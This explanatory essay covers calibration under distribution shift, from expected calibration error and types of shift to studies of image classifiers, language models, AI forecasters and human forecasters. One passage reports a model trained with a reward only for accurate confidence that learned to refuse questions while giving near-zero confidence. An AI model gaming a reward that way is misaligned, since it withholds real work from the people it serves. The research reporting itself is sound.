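# Distribution shift and calibration: why a predictor cannot certify its own reliability when the environment changes

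## Calibration and changes in the environment

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a predictor assigns to outcomes and how often those outcomes occur. A predictor here is anything that assigns such probabilities, such as a neural network that sorts photographs, a meteorologist, or an ideal reasoner in a philosophy paper. Its stated confidence is the probability it assigns to an answer or a forecast. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the standard illustration: out of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. A perfectly calibrated predictor meets that standard at every level of confidence it uses.

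A single forecast cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated. If she puts the chance of rain at 30% and it rains, she has not necessarily made a mistake. Hess (2025) points out in *Radar Maxima*, a paper on heavy-rain forecasting at the German weather service, that only forecasts of 0% or 100% are strictly right or wrong, and that judging the rest takes many cases. Measuring calibration therefore requires many cases with known outcomes, which machine learning researchers call labelled data.

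Suppose a forecaster has made 200 forecasts and has used only two levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Cases | Came true | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 88 | 88% | 2 points |
| 60% | 100 | 45 | 45% | 15 points |

The 90% forecasts are fine, since chance alone could easily produce 88 instead of 90. The 60% forecasts are overconfident. Such a table is usually summarized by the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and observed frequency, weighted by how often the forecaster uses each level of confidence. She used each level half the time, so the error is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.085, or 8.5 percentage points. The gaps are absolute values, so they cannot cancel. A forecaster who is 15 points too high on half her cases and 15 points too low on the other half has an error of 15 points, even though her average forecast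 matches the overall frequency.

Most predictors use far more than two levels of confidence, so measuring their calibration error requires grouping nearby levels into bins, and the result depends on the bins. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, calculates an error of about 0.10 for answers on nine pictures of cats, dogs and toads, using five bins. The same calculation on the same nine answers with ten bins, half of them empty, gives about 0.18. Larger samples help, but Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, explain that when a predictor's confidence varies continuously, the true expected calibration error is in general impossible to estimate reliably from finite data.

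People still want to know the calibration error because it limits how much they could gain by reinterpreting the forecasts. For example, an airline might cancel a flight whenever the stated chance of severe weather passes some threshold. If the forecasts have a calibration error of 0.085, no reinterpretation of the stated probabilities could lower the airline's expected loss by more than 0.085 (on a scale where the worst loss is at most 1). If the error is zero, the airline can use the stated probabilities as they are.

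### Accuracy and informativeness

A bad predictor can have low calibration error. Pavlovic gives the example of a set of ten pictures, seven of cats, two of dogs and one of a toad. A model that labels every picture "cat" with 70% confidence has a calibration error of zero, even though it gets both dogs and the toad wrong. Calibration is separate from accuracy, which is the share of answers that are right. A model that is right 95% of the time is badly calibrated if its confidence is always 99.9%, while one that is right half the time can be perfectly calibrated.

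In weather forecasting, the equivalent is a forecaster who gives the long-run rate of rain every morning, whatever the sky looks like. Hess calls such a forecast "perfectly calibrated" but adds that it "lacks informativeness". Because the forecast is the same every day, it can't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

Calibrated forecasts can still lack what statisticians call sharpness. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define sharpness as how concentrated the forecasts are on particular outcomes. They recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. The condition is needed because a forecaster who always declares one outcome certain is perfectly sharp but may be wrong every time.

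The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The forecaster in the table scores 0.188. A rival who gave 66.5%, the share that came true overall, to all 200 cases would have a calibration error of zero but a worse Brier score of 0.223. The miscalibrated forecaster is more useful because she can tell which cases are more likely. If she kept her two groups but relabelled them 88% and 45%, she would be calibrated too, and her score would improve to 0.177. However, she would need the outcomes of the 200 cases to work out those new labels.

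The rival was also perfectly calibrated only because he was given the rate for those 200 cases, which nobody has in advance. Hess remarks that forecasting the base rate is less trivial than it looks. A real forecaster has only the rate from earlier years and has to hope that it still holds.

### Why a good record carries over, when it does

A calibration table like the one above describes past cases. It applies to future forecasts only if future cases resemble the past ones in the right way. Statisticians make this precise with a condition called exchangeability, which holds when every ordering of the cases is equally likely. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that under this condition, given the whole pool of old and new cases, each case behaves like a random draw from the pool. So if about 90% of the pool's "90%" forecasts come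 true, a new "90%" forecast has about a 90% chance of coming true.

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than the more familiar one that cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution, because exchangeable cases can be strongly correlated. A reply to the forum post *What is calibration?* gives the example of forecasting which companies will fail this year. There is a 4% chance of an economic downturn, in which any given company has a 70% chance of failing; without a downturn the chance is 2.3%. The correct forecast for each company is therefore about 5%. Yet in almost any single year either around 2% of the companies fail or around 70% do, so a forecaster with exactly the right probabilities will seem to overestimate failures slightly in most years and underestimate them badly in a downturn.

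Companies within a given year may well be exchangeable, so if most of the first fifty have collapsed, the next fifty are in trouble. But companies from a calm year are not exchangeable with companies from a crash. For questions about downturns, a record of 10,000 companies over ten calm years therefore contains only ten observations. Large calibration studies can thus have far fewer relevant observations than their sample sizes suggest.

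Calibration is therefore a relation between a predictor and an environment, where the environment is the set of conditions that generates the cases. Gneiting and colleagues call calibration a "joint property" of the forecasts and the events, while sharpness is a property of the forecasts alone. If the environment changes, a predictor can lose its calibration even though the predictor itself has stayed the same. When people call a model "well calibrated" without further comment, they mean that it was calibrated in the environment where it was tested.

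Methods for improving calibration have the same limit. Guo and colleagues compare several ways of adjusting a trained network's confidence, and they explicitly assume that the training, adjustment and test data all come from the same distribution. When that assumption fails, the adjustment can be useless. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports this for models of geospatial imagery that were calibrated on clean images and tested on cloudy ones.

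### Kinds of change

A distribution shift is a difference between the old environment, in which a predictor was formed and tested, and the new one, in which people use it. Let x be the input the predictor receives and y the outcome. P(x) is how often each input appears, P(y) is how often each outcome occurs, and P(y given x) is the chance of an outcome once the input is known. An environment fixes the joint probability of x and y, which equals both P(x) times P(y given x) and P(y) times P(x given y). Each standard kind of shift changes one factor in one of these products and leaves the other factor unchanged.

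| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y given x) | A model trained on photos of cats and dogs meets cartoons of them |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x given y) | Flu becomes more common, with the same symptoms as before |
| Concept shift | P(y given x) | often P(x) | After a crash, borrowers with the same finances default more often |

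Covariate shift can break a predictor's calibration even though P(y given x) stays the same. A predictor that gave P(y given x) exactly would stay calibrated, but most predictors are calibrated only on average. Suppose a forecaster says "60%" on both breezy days, when it rains 80% of the time, and still days, when it rains 40% of the time. If the two types are equally common, her 60% is correct on average. In a season with three still days for every breezy one, it rains on only 50% of her "60%" days, so she is no longer calibrated, although the chance of rain on each type of day is the same as before.

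In label shift, the base rate of the outcome changes, but each outcome produces the same inputs as before. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends assuming label shift when the outcome causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have flu, and a model correctly gives a 50% chance of flu to patients with a certain set of symptoms. If an outbreak raises the share to 30%, the correct probability for those symptoms rises to about 79%, but a model that nobody has adjusted or retrained will still give 50%. Anyone who knows the new rate can correct the model's probabilities. The odds of flu among patients have risen from 1 to 9 to 3 to 7, a factor of 27/7, so the odds for each prediction must be multiplied by 27/7. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the same correction in logarithmic form.

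P(y given x) has changed in the flu outbreak too, so the outbreak could strictly be called concept shift. By convention, however, that term covers changes in the link between input and outcome that a new base rate does not explain. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the examples of diagnostic criteria for mental illness and job titles, where the definitions change over time. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as the common case for lenders. The same salary and payment history then indicate a different risk of default than they did a year earlier. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) rates concept shift the hardest kind for any system that learns from examples, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in how inputs and outcomes are related.

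Real changes rarely fit neatly into these categories, and sometimes the environment changes only because the predictor is used on a different population. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used university students as its healthy group. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly, but by age, hormones, diet and drinking habits as much as by disease. The environment would have changed as soon as the company used the test on real patients.

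The speed of a change in the environment matters as much as its kind. When change is gradual, recent cases are nearly exchangeable with new ones, so someone who keeps collecting outcomes can keep adjusting the predictor. For example, a traffic camera's lens wears down over years, and last month's pictures remain a good guide to today's. After an abrupt change, there are at first no comparable cases to adjust with. On the morning after an economic crash, all of a lender's labelled data come from the previous economy, and the first informative defaults may be months away. Until then, the lender has to keep approving or refusing loans using probabilities of unknown quality.

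Acting on a model's predictions can also change the environment. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a lender whose model predicts that applicants who wear Oxfords will repay and applicants who wear sneakers will default. The predictions are accurate at first, but once the lender starts approving loans based on footwear, applicants notice and all wear Oxfords, so footwear no longer indicates who will repay.

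Errors in a predictive policing model are harder to detect than the footwear model's errors, which will become visible when the loans go bad. If police send more patrols where a model predicts more crime, they will discover more crime there, and those discoveries enter the records used to train the next version. Anyone checking the model would use the same records, so it could look well calibrated against recorded crime while its predictions drift away from the crime that actually occurs.

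### The question

The question is whether a predictor can show that it is still calibrated after a possible change in the environment, without using outcomes from the new environment. A self-check is any test that uses only the predictor's inputs, outputs, internal workings and old data, including the outcomes of old cases. Examples include a model measuring how unusual its new inputs look and a forecaster asking herself whether she still feels sure.

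A predictor can detect some changes from its inputs alone, such as when a model trained on photos starts receiving cartoons. Certifying that it is still reliable is harder, because the inputs can look exactly the same whether or not their relationship to the outcomes has changed.

A forecaster who cannot prove that she is still calibrated in a new situation may still have good reason to believe it. To prove it, she would have to rule out every environment that fits her evidence and in which her probabilities are wrong. To have reason to believe it, she only needs those environments to be improbable. For example, a meteorologist with twenty years of good forecasts cannot prove that the link between falling pressure and rain did not change overnight. But she knows a good deal about why the link exists, and on an ordinary day she has no sign that anything has disturbed it. A lender with an equally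 good record cannot prove that he is still calibrated on the morning after a banking collapse either, and he has much less reason to believe it, even if his model is equally well made. The difference lies in what each of them knows about how stable the environment is, and a calibration table does not contain that information.

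## How trained predictors lose calibration

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit past cases. Developers usually stop adjusting the parameters before anyone uses the model, so the reliability of its probabilities in a new environment depends on what it learned from the old data. There are several reasons to expect ordinary training to make those probabilities unreliable.

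### Features that stop predicting

Training repeatedly compares a model's probabilities with the known outcomes and changes the parameters slightly to improve the fit. This favors any feature that predicted the outcome in the training data, whether the connection is lasting or held only where the data was collected.

Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine mainly for its sickest patients, and the machine leaves a small mark on every image. Pneumonia is present in 80% of patients whose images have the mark and 20% of the rest. A model that uses only the mark to predict pneumonia, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, is perfectly calibrated at this hospital. A second hospital uses the same kind of machine for everyone, and 30% of its patients have pneumonia. The model gives each of them an 80% probability of pneumonia, which is 50 points too high on average, even though pneumonia looks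 the same on an X-ray at both hospitals.

In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter language model whether the model would answer a question correctly. The probe's expected calibration error was 0.12 on mathematics, which it was trained on, and 0.71 on programming. The language model solved 77% of the programming problems, so a probe that gave every answer a 100% chance of being correct would have had an error of only 0.23. The trained probe must therefore have given very low probabilities to many problems that the model solved. Li and colleagues suspect that such probes pick up superficial patterns, such as how difficult a problem looks. Their experiment doesn't identify the patterns, but whatever the probe had learned to associate with failure in mathematics did not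 indicate failure in programming.

### Confidence far from the training data

Nothing in standard training makes a model unsure about inputs unlike any it has seen. Suppose a model tells two species of fish apart by length, and every fish in the training data was within 2 centimetres of the dividing line between them. The model gives a fish that is z centimetres over the line a probability of 1/(1 + e^−z) of belonging to the longer species. That is 88% at 2 centimetres over and 99.995% at 10. The training data contained no fish 10 centimetres over the line, and such a fish may well belong to a third species, yet the model is more confident about it than about any fish it learned from. This happens because the formula depends only on distance from the dividing line, not on how many similar fish the training data contained.

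*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested neural networks on data that included unfamiliar kinds of input. In one test, networks trained to recognize handwritten digits received images that contained no digits. Most of the methods compared still assigned high confidence to particular digits. In another test, networks trained to identify 10 kinds of bacteria from DNA sequences received sequences from those 10 mixed with 60 unfamiliar kinds. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

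### Corrections fitted to old cases

Developers often adjust a model's confidence after training. The most common method is temperature scaling, one of those that Guo and colleagues compared. A classifier computes a score for each possible answer and converts the scores z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T, the temperature, before the conversion:

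pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + …)

Suppose a predictor gives a picture scores of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "toad". At a temperature of 1, which leaves the scores unchanged, the probability of "cat" is e⁴/(e⁴ + e² + e¹) = 54.6/64.7, or 84%. A temperature of 2 divides the scores to 2, 1 and 0.5, and the same calculation gives 7.39/11.76, or 63%.

| Answer | Score | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 8 |
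|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 84% | 63% | 41% |
| Dog | 2 | 11% | 23% | 32% |
| Toad | 1 | 4% | 14% | 28% |

Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the answers, so it doesn't affect accuracy. To choose T, developers take labelled cases that they held back from training and find the value that gives the correct answers the highest probabilities (strictly, the lowest average negative logarithm of those probabilities). If answers with these scores were right 63% of the time in the held-back cases, a temperature of 2 fits them. If the pictures then get blurrier and such answers are right only 41% of the time, the correct temperature becomes 8. The model still uses 2, so it still gives these answers a probability of 63%, which is 22 points too high. Developers would need labelled blurry pictures to find the new temperature.

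Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, measured how well a temperature transfers between datasets. They took four language models and tested them on multiple-choice questions, with a temperature fitted either to questions of the same kind or to a general question-answering dataset. These were the calibration errors:

| Model | No correction | Fitted to other data | Fitted to similar questions |
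|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

With matching data, the correction works very well for all four models. With other data, it does worse than no correction for two of them, helps Mistral a little, and works almost perfectly for OLMo 2. Someone with only the other dataset could not have known which result to expect.

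### Shift caused by optimization

The lender's decisions changed his environment because his applicants all reacted by starting to wear Oxfords. A system can also change its environment through how it chooses among options, even if nobody reacts.

Suppose a chemist has 100 candidate molecules, all of which would score 50 in a laboratory test. A model predicts their scores with random errors that follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the chemist picks the molecule with the highest prediction, that prediction will be about 75 on average, even though the molecule would still score 50, because the highest of 100 predictions is almost always a large overestimate. With 1,000 molecules, it would be about 82. Decision theorists call this overestimation the optimizer's curse.

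A calibrated model would avoid this problem. Molecules it scores at 75 must average 75, so in this pool it would have to predict 50 for everything. But this protection holds only while the candidates come from the same pool. Suppose a second model gives some molecules a 90% chance of working. In the old data, 94% of these are of an ordinary type that works 95% of the time, and 6% have an odd structure that works only 10% of the time, so the 90% is right on average. The chemist then runs a program that generates new molecules and keeps the ones the model rates highly. If the odd structures are easy to generate, they could come to make up half of the program's output, and a 90% rating would then mean a 53% chance. A longer search tends to make the ratings less accurate, because it tries more molecules unlike any in the training data, where the ratings are extrapolations like the one for the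 giant fish.

Something similar probably happens when developers turn a language model into an assistant. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then tune it to follow instructions, often by optimizing its answers against a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites earlier evidence that reward models give confident answers higher scores whether or not they are correct, so optimizing against them makes the language model overconfident. In the paper's own tests of six open models on multiple-choice questions, instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by an average of 13.1 points. For one small model, Qwen3 4B, the error rose from 0.04 to 0.24. The questions were the same before and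 after tuning, so the change was in the predictor rather than the environment. However, tuning involves several steps, and this experiment doesn't isolate the reward model's effect.

Optimizing for calibration can also reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues first trained a model to answer mathematics problems correctly, then trained it further with a reward only for accurate confidence. The model started refusing to answer. When asked for the value of x that makes two vectors parallel, it replied that it needed more context and gave a confidence of 0.3%. That confidence was accurate, because a refusal never counts as correct. Jin and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem with one variant of their training method, which cut Mistral's calibration error from 0.335 to 0.092 but also lowered its accuracy from 60% to 26%. Researchers who train models to state their confidence therefore usually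 keep a reward for correct answers.

### Image classifiers in new conditions

Until 2019, researchers mostly tested calibration on data from the same source as the training data. Ovadia and colleagues then ran the first large comparison of methods under shift. They distorted test images from CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in 10 classes, and ImageNet, which has larger ones in 1,000. They used 16 types of distortion, such as blurring, each at five strengths. For a model that predicts clicks on online adverts, they randomly replaced some of the input categories to imitate how such categories appear and disappear. The table gives the median calibration error across the altered versions of each dataset.

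| Data | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| Advert clicks | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |

Calibration got worse as the shift grew with every method tested, and good calibration on the original test data usually did not predict good calibration on the shifted data. Temperature scaling still helped when distortions were weak but lost much of its benefit when they were strong. Its calibration error was at least 0.18 in the worst quarter of the CIFAR-10 tests, and it did more harm than good for models predicting advert clicks.

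The best method overall was the ensemble, which averages the probabilities from several networks trained separately from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so the average becomes less confident where it should. This works only if the networks disagree, and ten networks trained on the first hospital's X-rays could all learn to rely on the mark and make the same errors at the second hospital.

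Artificial blur only roughly approximates the changes that occur in practice, so Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used real ones in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models on eight tasks, with images that included mammograms from different scanners, chest X-rays from different patient populations, tissue slides with different staining, and wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. They combined five training methods with ten methods for correcting confidence afterwards.

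Methods designed specifically for shift had no reliable advantage. One adjusts confidence according to how far an input lies from the training data. It helped a lot on mammograms, made little difference on three other tasks, and worsened calibration on the tissue slides when combined with some corrections. Another had achieved the best published results on artificially distorted images. Its fitting data, unlike that of ordinary corrections, includes images unrelated to the task, in this case photographs of textures. Plain temperature scaling did at least as well when Roschewitz and colleagues gave it the same photographs.

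Temperature scaling has only one setting, so pictures of textures can improve a model's calibration on chest X-rays from another population only by raising the temperature, which makes the model less confident about everything. Using them therefore assumes that the new environment will be harder than the old one. The textures helped in these tests, where models were usually overconfident after the shift, but on several tasks they worsened calibration on data from the original source. They would also worsen calibration in an environment that had become easier. They tended to worsen the calibration of ensembles too, perhaps because averaging had already lowered the ensembles' confidence.

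### Language models on new tasks

Many language models can state their confidence in words or numbers, and developers can train them to do it better. The training needs questions whose answers a computer can check, so it often uses mathematics. Developers hope the skill will carry over to other subjects.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, tested this with models of 7 and 30 billion parameters. Their method asks the model for its confidence before it starts reasoning and again after it has answered. It trains the first estimate to match the share of the model's attempts at that problem that succeed, and the second to match whether this particular answer is right. The researchers trained the models on about 30,000 mathematics problems, then tested them on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), trivia (TriviaQA) and very hard factual questions (SimpleQA). The table below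 gives the calibration errors for the 30-billion-parameter model. The last column is for a simpler method that asks for confidence only once, before the reasoning.

| Questions | Before training | CALIBER | Confidence before reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.137 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| GPQA | 0.248 | 0.025 | 0.190 |
| TriviaQA | 0.298 | 0.111 | 0.183 |
| SimpleQA | 0.887 | 0.399 | 0.756 |

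The two methods look equally good on mathematics, but the simpler one produced a model whose confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The model answered 83% of the mathematics problems correctly, 61% of GPQA, 62% of TriviaQA and 5% of SimpleQA. Its four calibration errors are almost exactly those of a model that gives 80% confidence to every question. It had learned roughly how often it succeeds at mathematics and kept reporting that number on the other three benchmarks.

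CALIBER's calibration partly carried over to tests outside mathematics. Its calibration error on GPQA was almost as low as on mathematics, and on every test the error was well below its level before training. But on SimpleQA, its average confidence was at least 35%, although it answered only 5% of the questions correctly.

Li and colleagues had similar results with CoCA, a method that also trains on mathematics and asks for confidence before the answer. The simpler method in the table has the same basic design, but CoCA rewards the confidence and the answer separately. For a 7-billion-parameter model, CoCA reduced the calibration error from 0.52 to 0.10 on mathematics, from 0.22 to 0.16 on programming and from 0.58 to 0.26 on factual questions. On programming, CoCA did much better than the probe, though both used the same underlying model and trained on mathematics. So how well confidence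 carries over to a new task depends a good deal on how developers train it, not only on how different the task is.

The layout of a conversation can change a model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six chat models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as something the user had written. The models were more confident in the same answer when it was presented as their own, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on how the researchers asked. Who wrote an answer doesn't affect whether it is true, so at least one of the two confidence levels must be wrong. It was mostly the higher one, and presenting a model's answers as the user's improved calibration without retraining. A model that checks its own answers in the usual chat layout will therefore tend to rate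 them too highly.

The difficulty of a test also affects calibration. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compared the stated confidence of 11 commercial and open models, released in 2025 or earlier, with their accuracy. Confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%, but the models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, as people are.

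To isolate the effect of difficulty, the researchers asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The models also had to give the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years of the truth. The researchers could calculate the true probability from official life tables. The models' confidence rose as the margin widened, but by less than the true probability did. For a margin of 1 year, they gave an average probability of 34%, compared with a true figure of 10%. For a margin of 20 years, they gave 81%, compared with 92%.

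A predictor like this can look calibrated until the mix of questions changes, as with the forecaster's breezy and still days. In a test with two 20-year questions for every 1-year question, average confidence and average accuracy would both be about 65%. If all the questions were then hard, average confidence would be 25 percentage points too high.

### Does broader training solve the problem?

Models trained on more varied data are often better calibrated in new conditions. Roschewitz and colleagues compared classifiers trained from scratch with classifiers that started from a foundation model, a network already trained on a very large general collection of images. The classifiers that started from a foundation model were substantially better calibrated after the shift, whichever correction the researchers applied. Further tests indicated that the benefit came from the earlier training,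 not the networks' larger size. Ensembles of these classifiers gave the best results in the study.

Larger models seem to be better calibrated in some cases but not in others. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the width of their image networks and found no improvement under moderate or strong distortion. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the larger chat model in each of three families had the lower error (0.11 against 0.17 for Llama 3.1, for example), but they did not test the models under a shift. CALIBER's larger model did better than the smaller one on GPQA but worse on TriviaQA and SimpleQA. With CoCA, the smallest of three models, with 1.5 billion parameters, had an error of only 0.09 on each of mathematics, programming and factual questions.

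Training a model to reason at length before it answers may affect its calibration more than its size does. On the questions about age at death, Michael and colleagues found an average calibration error of 0.04 for five reasoning models and 0.15 for six ordinary chat models. The reasoning models' confidence also correlated more strongly with the true probabilities, at 0.94 compared with 0.48 for the chat models.

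Broad training probably helps because it leaves fewer conditions that are new to the model. If the pneumonia model had trained on X-rays from a hundred hospitals, the mark would have correlated with pneumonia at some and not at others, so training would have rewarded relying on it much less. This may be enough for many practical shifts. It helps less with concept shift, since even fifty years of loans contain no data on how borrowers will behave after a new kind of crash.

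### The records of AI forecasters

AI systems that forecast world events constantly face changing environments. Most are language models with added software for searching the news and weighing evidence. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that the best of them had probably caught up with superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting such events. ForecastBench is the institute's running test of forecasters on questions about the future. The Hindustan Times reported, in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, that on September 5 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth.

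Some people dispute the comparison with humans. The forecasting firm Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters' scores on ForecastBench come from a single exercise in 2024. Dominus (2026) calculated in a forum post that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had reliably beaten the market prices they were given with some of the questions. Even if AI forecasters are as good as their scores, those scores cover a limited range of conditions. The Metaculus Cup's forecasts extend four months ahead, and Good Judgment pointed out in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, written before the July announcement, that the ForecastBench questions with known outcomes were mostly the shortest-term ones.

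Questions from the same few months also share an environment, as companies do in the same year, so results from a period without a major upheaval give no evidence of how well a forecaster handles one. The way AI forecasters work makes this somewhat concerning. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, from the newsletter Telling the Future, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, praises AI systems for grounding almost every part of a forecast in historical base rates. This is a great advantage while the rates hold, but after an abrupt change they are the part of the forecast most likely to be out of date.

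Developers can already rerun an AI forecaster on past questions, using only the news available at the time. In principle they could test one on the weeks before and after a historical crash, but a language model has usually read about the crash in its training data, so a fair test needs a model whose data stop before it. A game avoids this problem. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes experiments by the Forecasting Research Institute with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. The experiments are meant to test whether AI systems can predict the effects of such a change. In a test by the institute about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" than on ordinary ones, which gives some reason to doubt that they can.

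AI progress is the closest thing to a real test of calibration in a changing environment. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI did solve one. One such miss proves little, but years of misses in the same direction are more worrying. Astral Codex Ten reports two explanations. The first is that all questions about AI progress depend on the same underlying trend, so one big mistake showed up many times. The second is that starting from historical rates and adjusting slightly, which works well elsewhere, fails in a field changing this fast. The second explanation has some support, because forecasters had several years of outcomes to learn from and their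 estimates were still too low.

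## How human forecasters lose calibration

People become calibrated much as models do, by comparing their probabilities with what happened and adjusting. Unlike most trained models, they keep learning while they work. But they can learn only as fast as they see outcomes, and each outcome reflects the environment that produced it.

### How people become calibrated

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. In 1977 the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler compared rain forecasts made in Chicago with the weather that followed. When the forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained close to 30% of the time, and most of the other probabilities they gave were about as accurate.

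A forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day soon finds out whether it rained, and the answer is rarely in doubt. She also gets many similar cases, which she needs to detect calibration errors. Suppose only 80% of her 90% forecasts come true in the long run. Out of 20 such forecasts, about 16 will come true instead of 18, a difference luck could easily explain. Out of 100, about 80 will come true instead of 90, which luck would very rarely produce. She may collect 100 of these forecasts in a year or two, but someone who makes one a year would need a century.

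*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) argues that intuition deserves trust only if the environment contains stable cues to what will happen and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached this conclusion together, although Kahneman had spent much of his career studying experts' errors and Klein had studied the successes of people such as fire commanders. In their view, stock picking and political forecasting many years ahead lack such cues, so practice doesn't help much.

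Feedback can also mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if its feedback is plentiful and accurate, and "wicked" if the feedback is missing or distorted. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before any symptoms appeared. The physician felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread typhoid himself and his predictions usually came true.

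In a 2015 paper, Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer call an environment kind if the setting where a person learns matches the setting where she applies what she learned, and wicked if it doesn't. By this definition, an abrupt change can make a kind environment wicked, however well the forecaster learned.

Superforecasters earned their name in tournaments on world events, which were fairly good places to learn because most questions had answers within months and the organizers scored every forecast. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. In contrast, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a field with "slow accuracy feedback" and no good short-term stand-ins for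 the outcomes that matter. A superforecaster who moves from elections to existential risk keeps her habits, but her record only measures how well she forecast elections.

### Why confidence does not fall when the environment changes

Kahneman and Klein warn that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether her judgment is sound. People tend to feel sure when the information in front of them fits together and a judgment comes easily, and both can happen even when that information no longer predicts the outcome.

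Suppose a loan officer has read 5,000 applications. When she sees a steady salary and a clean payment history, she immediately expects the applicant to repay, because nearly everyone like that has repaid. The morning after a banking collapse, she would reach the same conclusion from the same application just as quickly, because she remembers no cases from the new economy that would make her hesitate.

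An unfamiliar kind of application might well make her hesitate, so her confidence does respond to some covariate shifts. Concept shift is harder for her to notice because the applications look the same as before. Even if she has read about the collapse and decided to be less confident, she can't yet check how much less confident she should be.

Finance executives seem to be less calibrated when markets are more uncertain. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey analyzed ten years of surveys in which executives forecast the return of the US stock market over the next year. The executives gave a low figure and a high figure, with a 10% chance that the return would fall below the range and a 10% chance that it would exceed it, so the range should have contained the return 80% of the time. Across more than 13,300 forecasts, it did so only 36% of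 the time. When markets were more uncertain, the executives lowered the bottom of their ranges, but not by enough, and their calibration was at its worst.

Market upheavals can't explain most of this. For the executives to have been calibrated in normal times, at least 55% of the forecasts would have had to come from abnormal times, even if every one of those ranges missed. So most of the miscalibration was ordinary overconfidence, and upheavals made it worse. If returns follow a bell curve and the ranges were centered correctly, a range that catches 36% of outcomes is a little over a third as wide as it should be.

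These forecasts are not independent, so ten years of one-year returns provide only about ten observations. The finding holds even on this very cautious count, because if each range had really had an 80% chance of containing the return, the chance of four or fewer of the ten returns falling inside their ranges would be about 0.6%.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists in these fields. Others were superforecasters, whose record, as the institute noted in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, was for accuracy over short periods. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, which the institute reviewed in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential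 risk forecasting tournament?*

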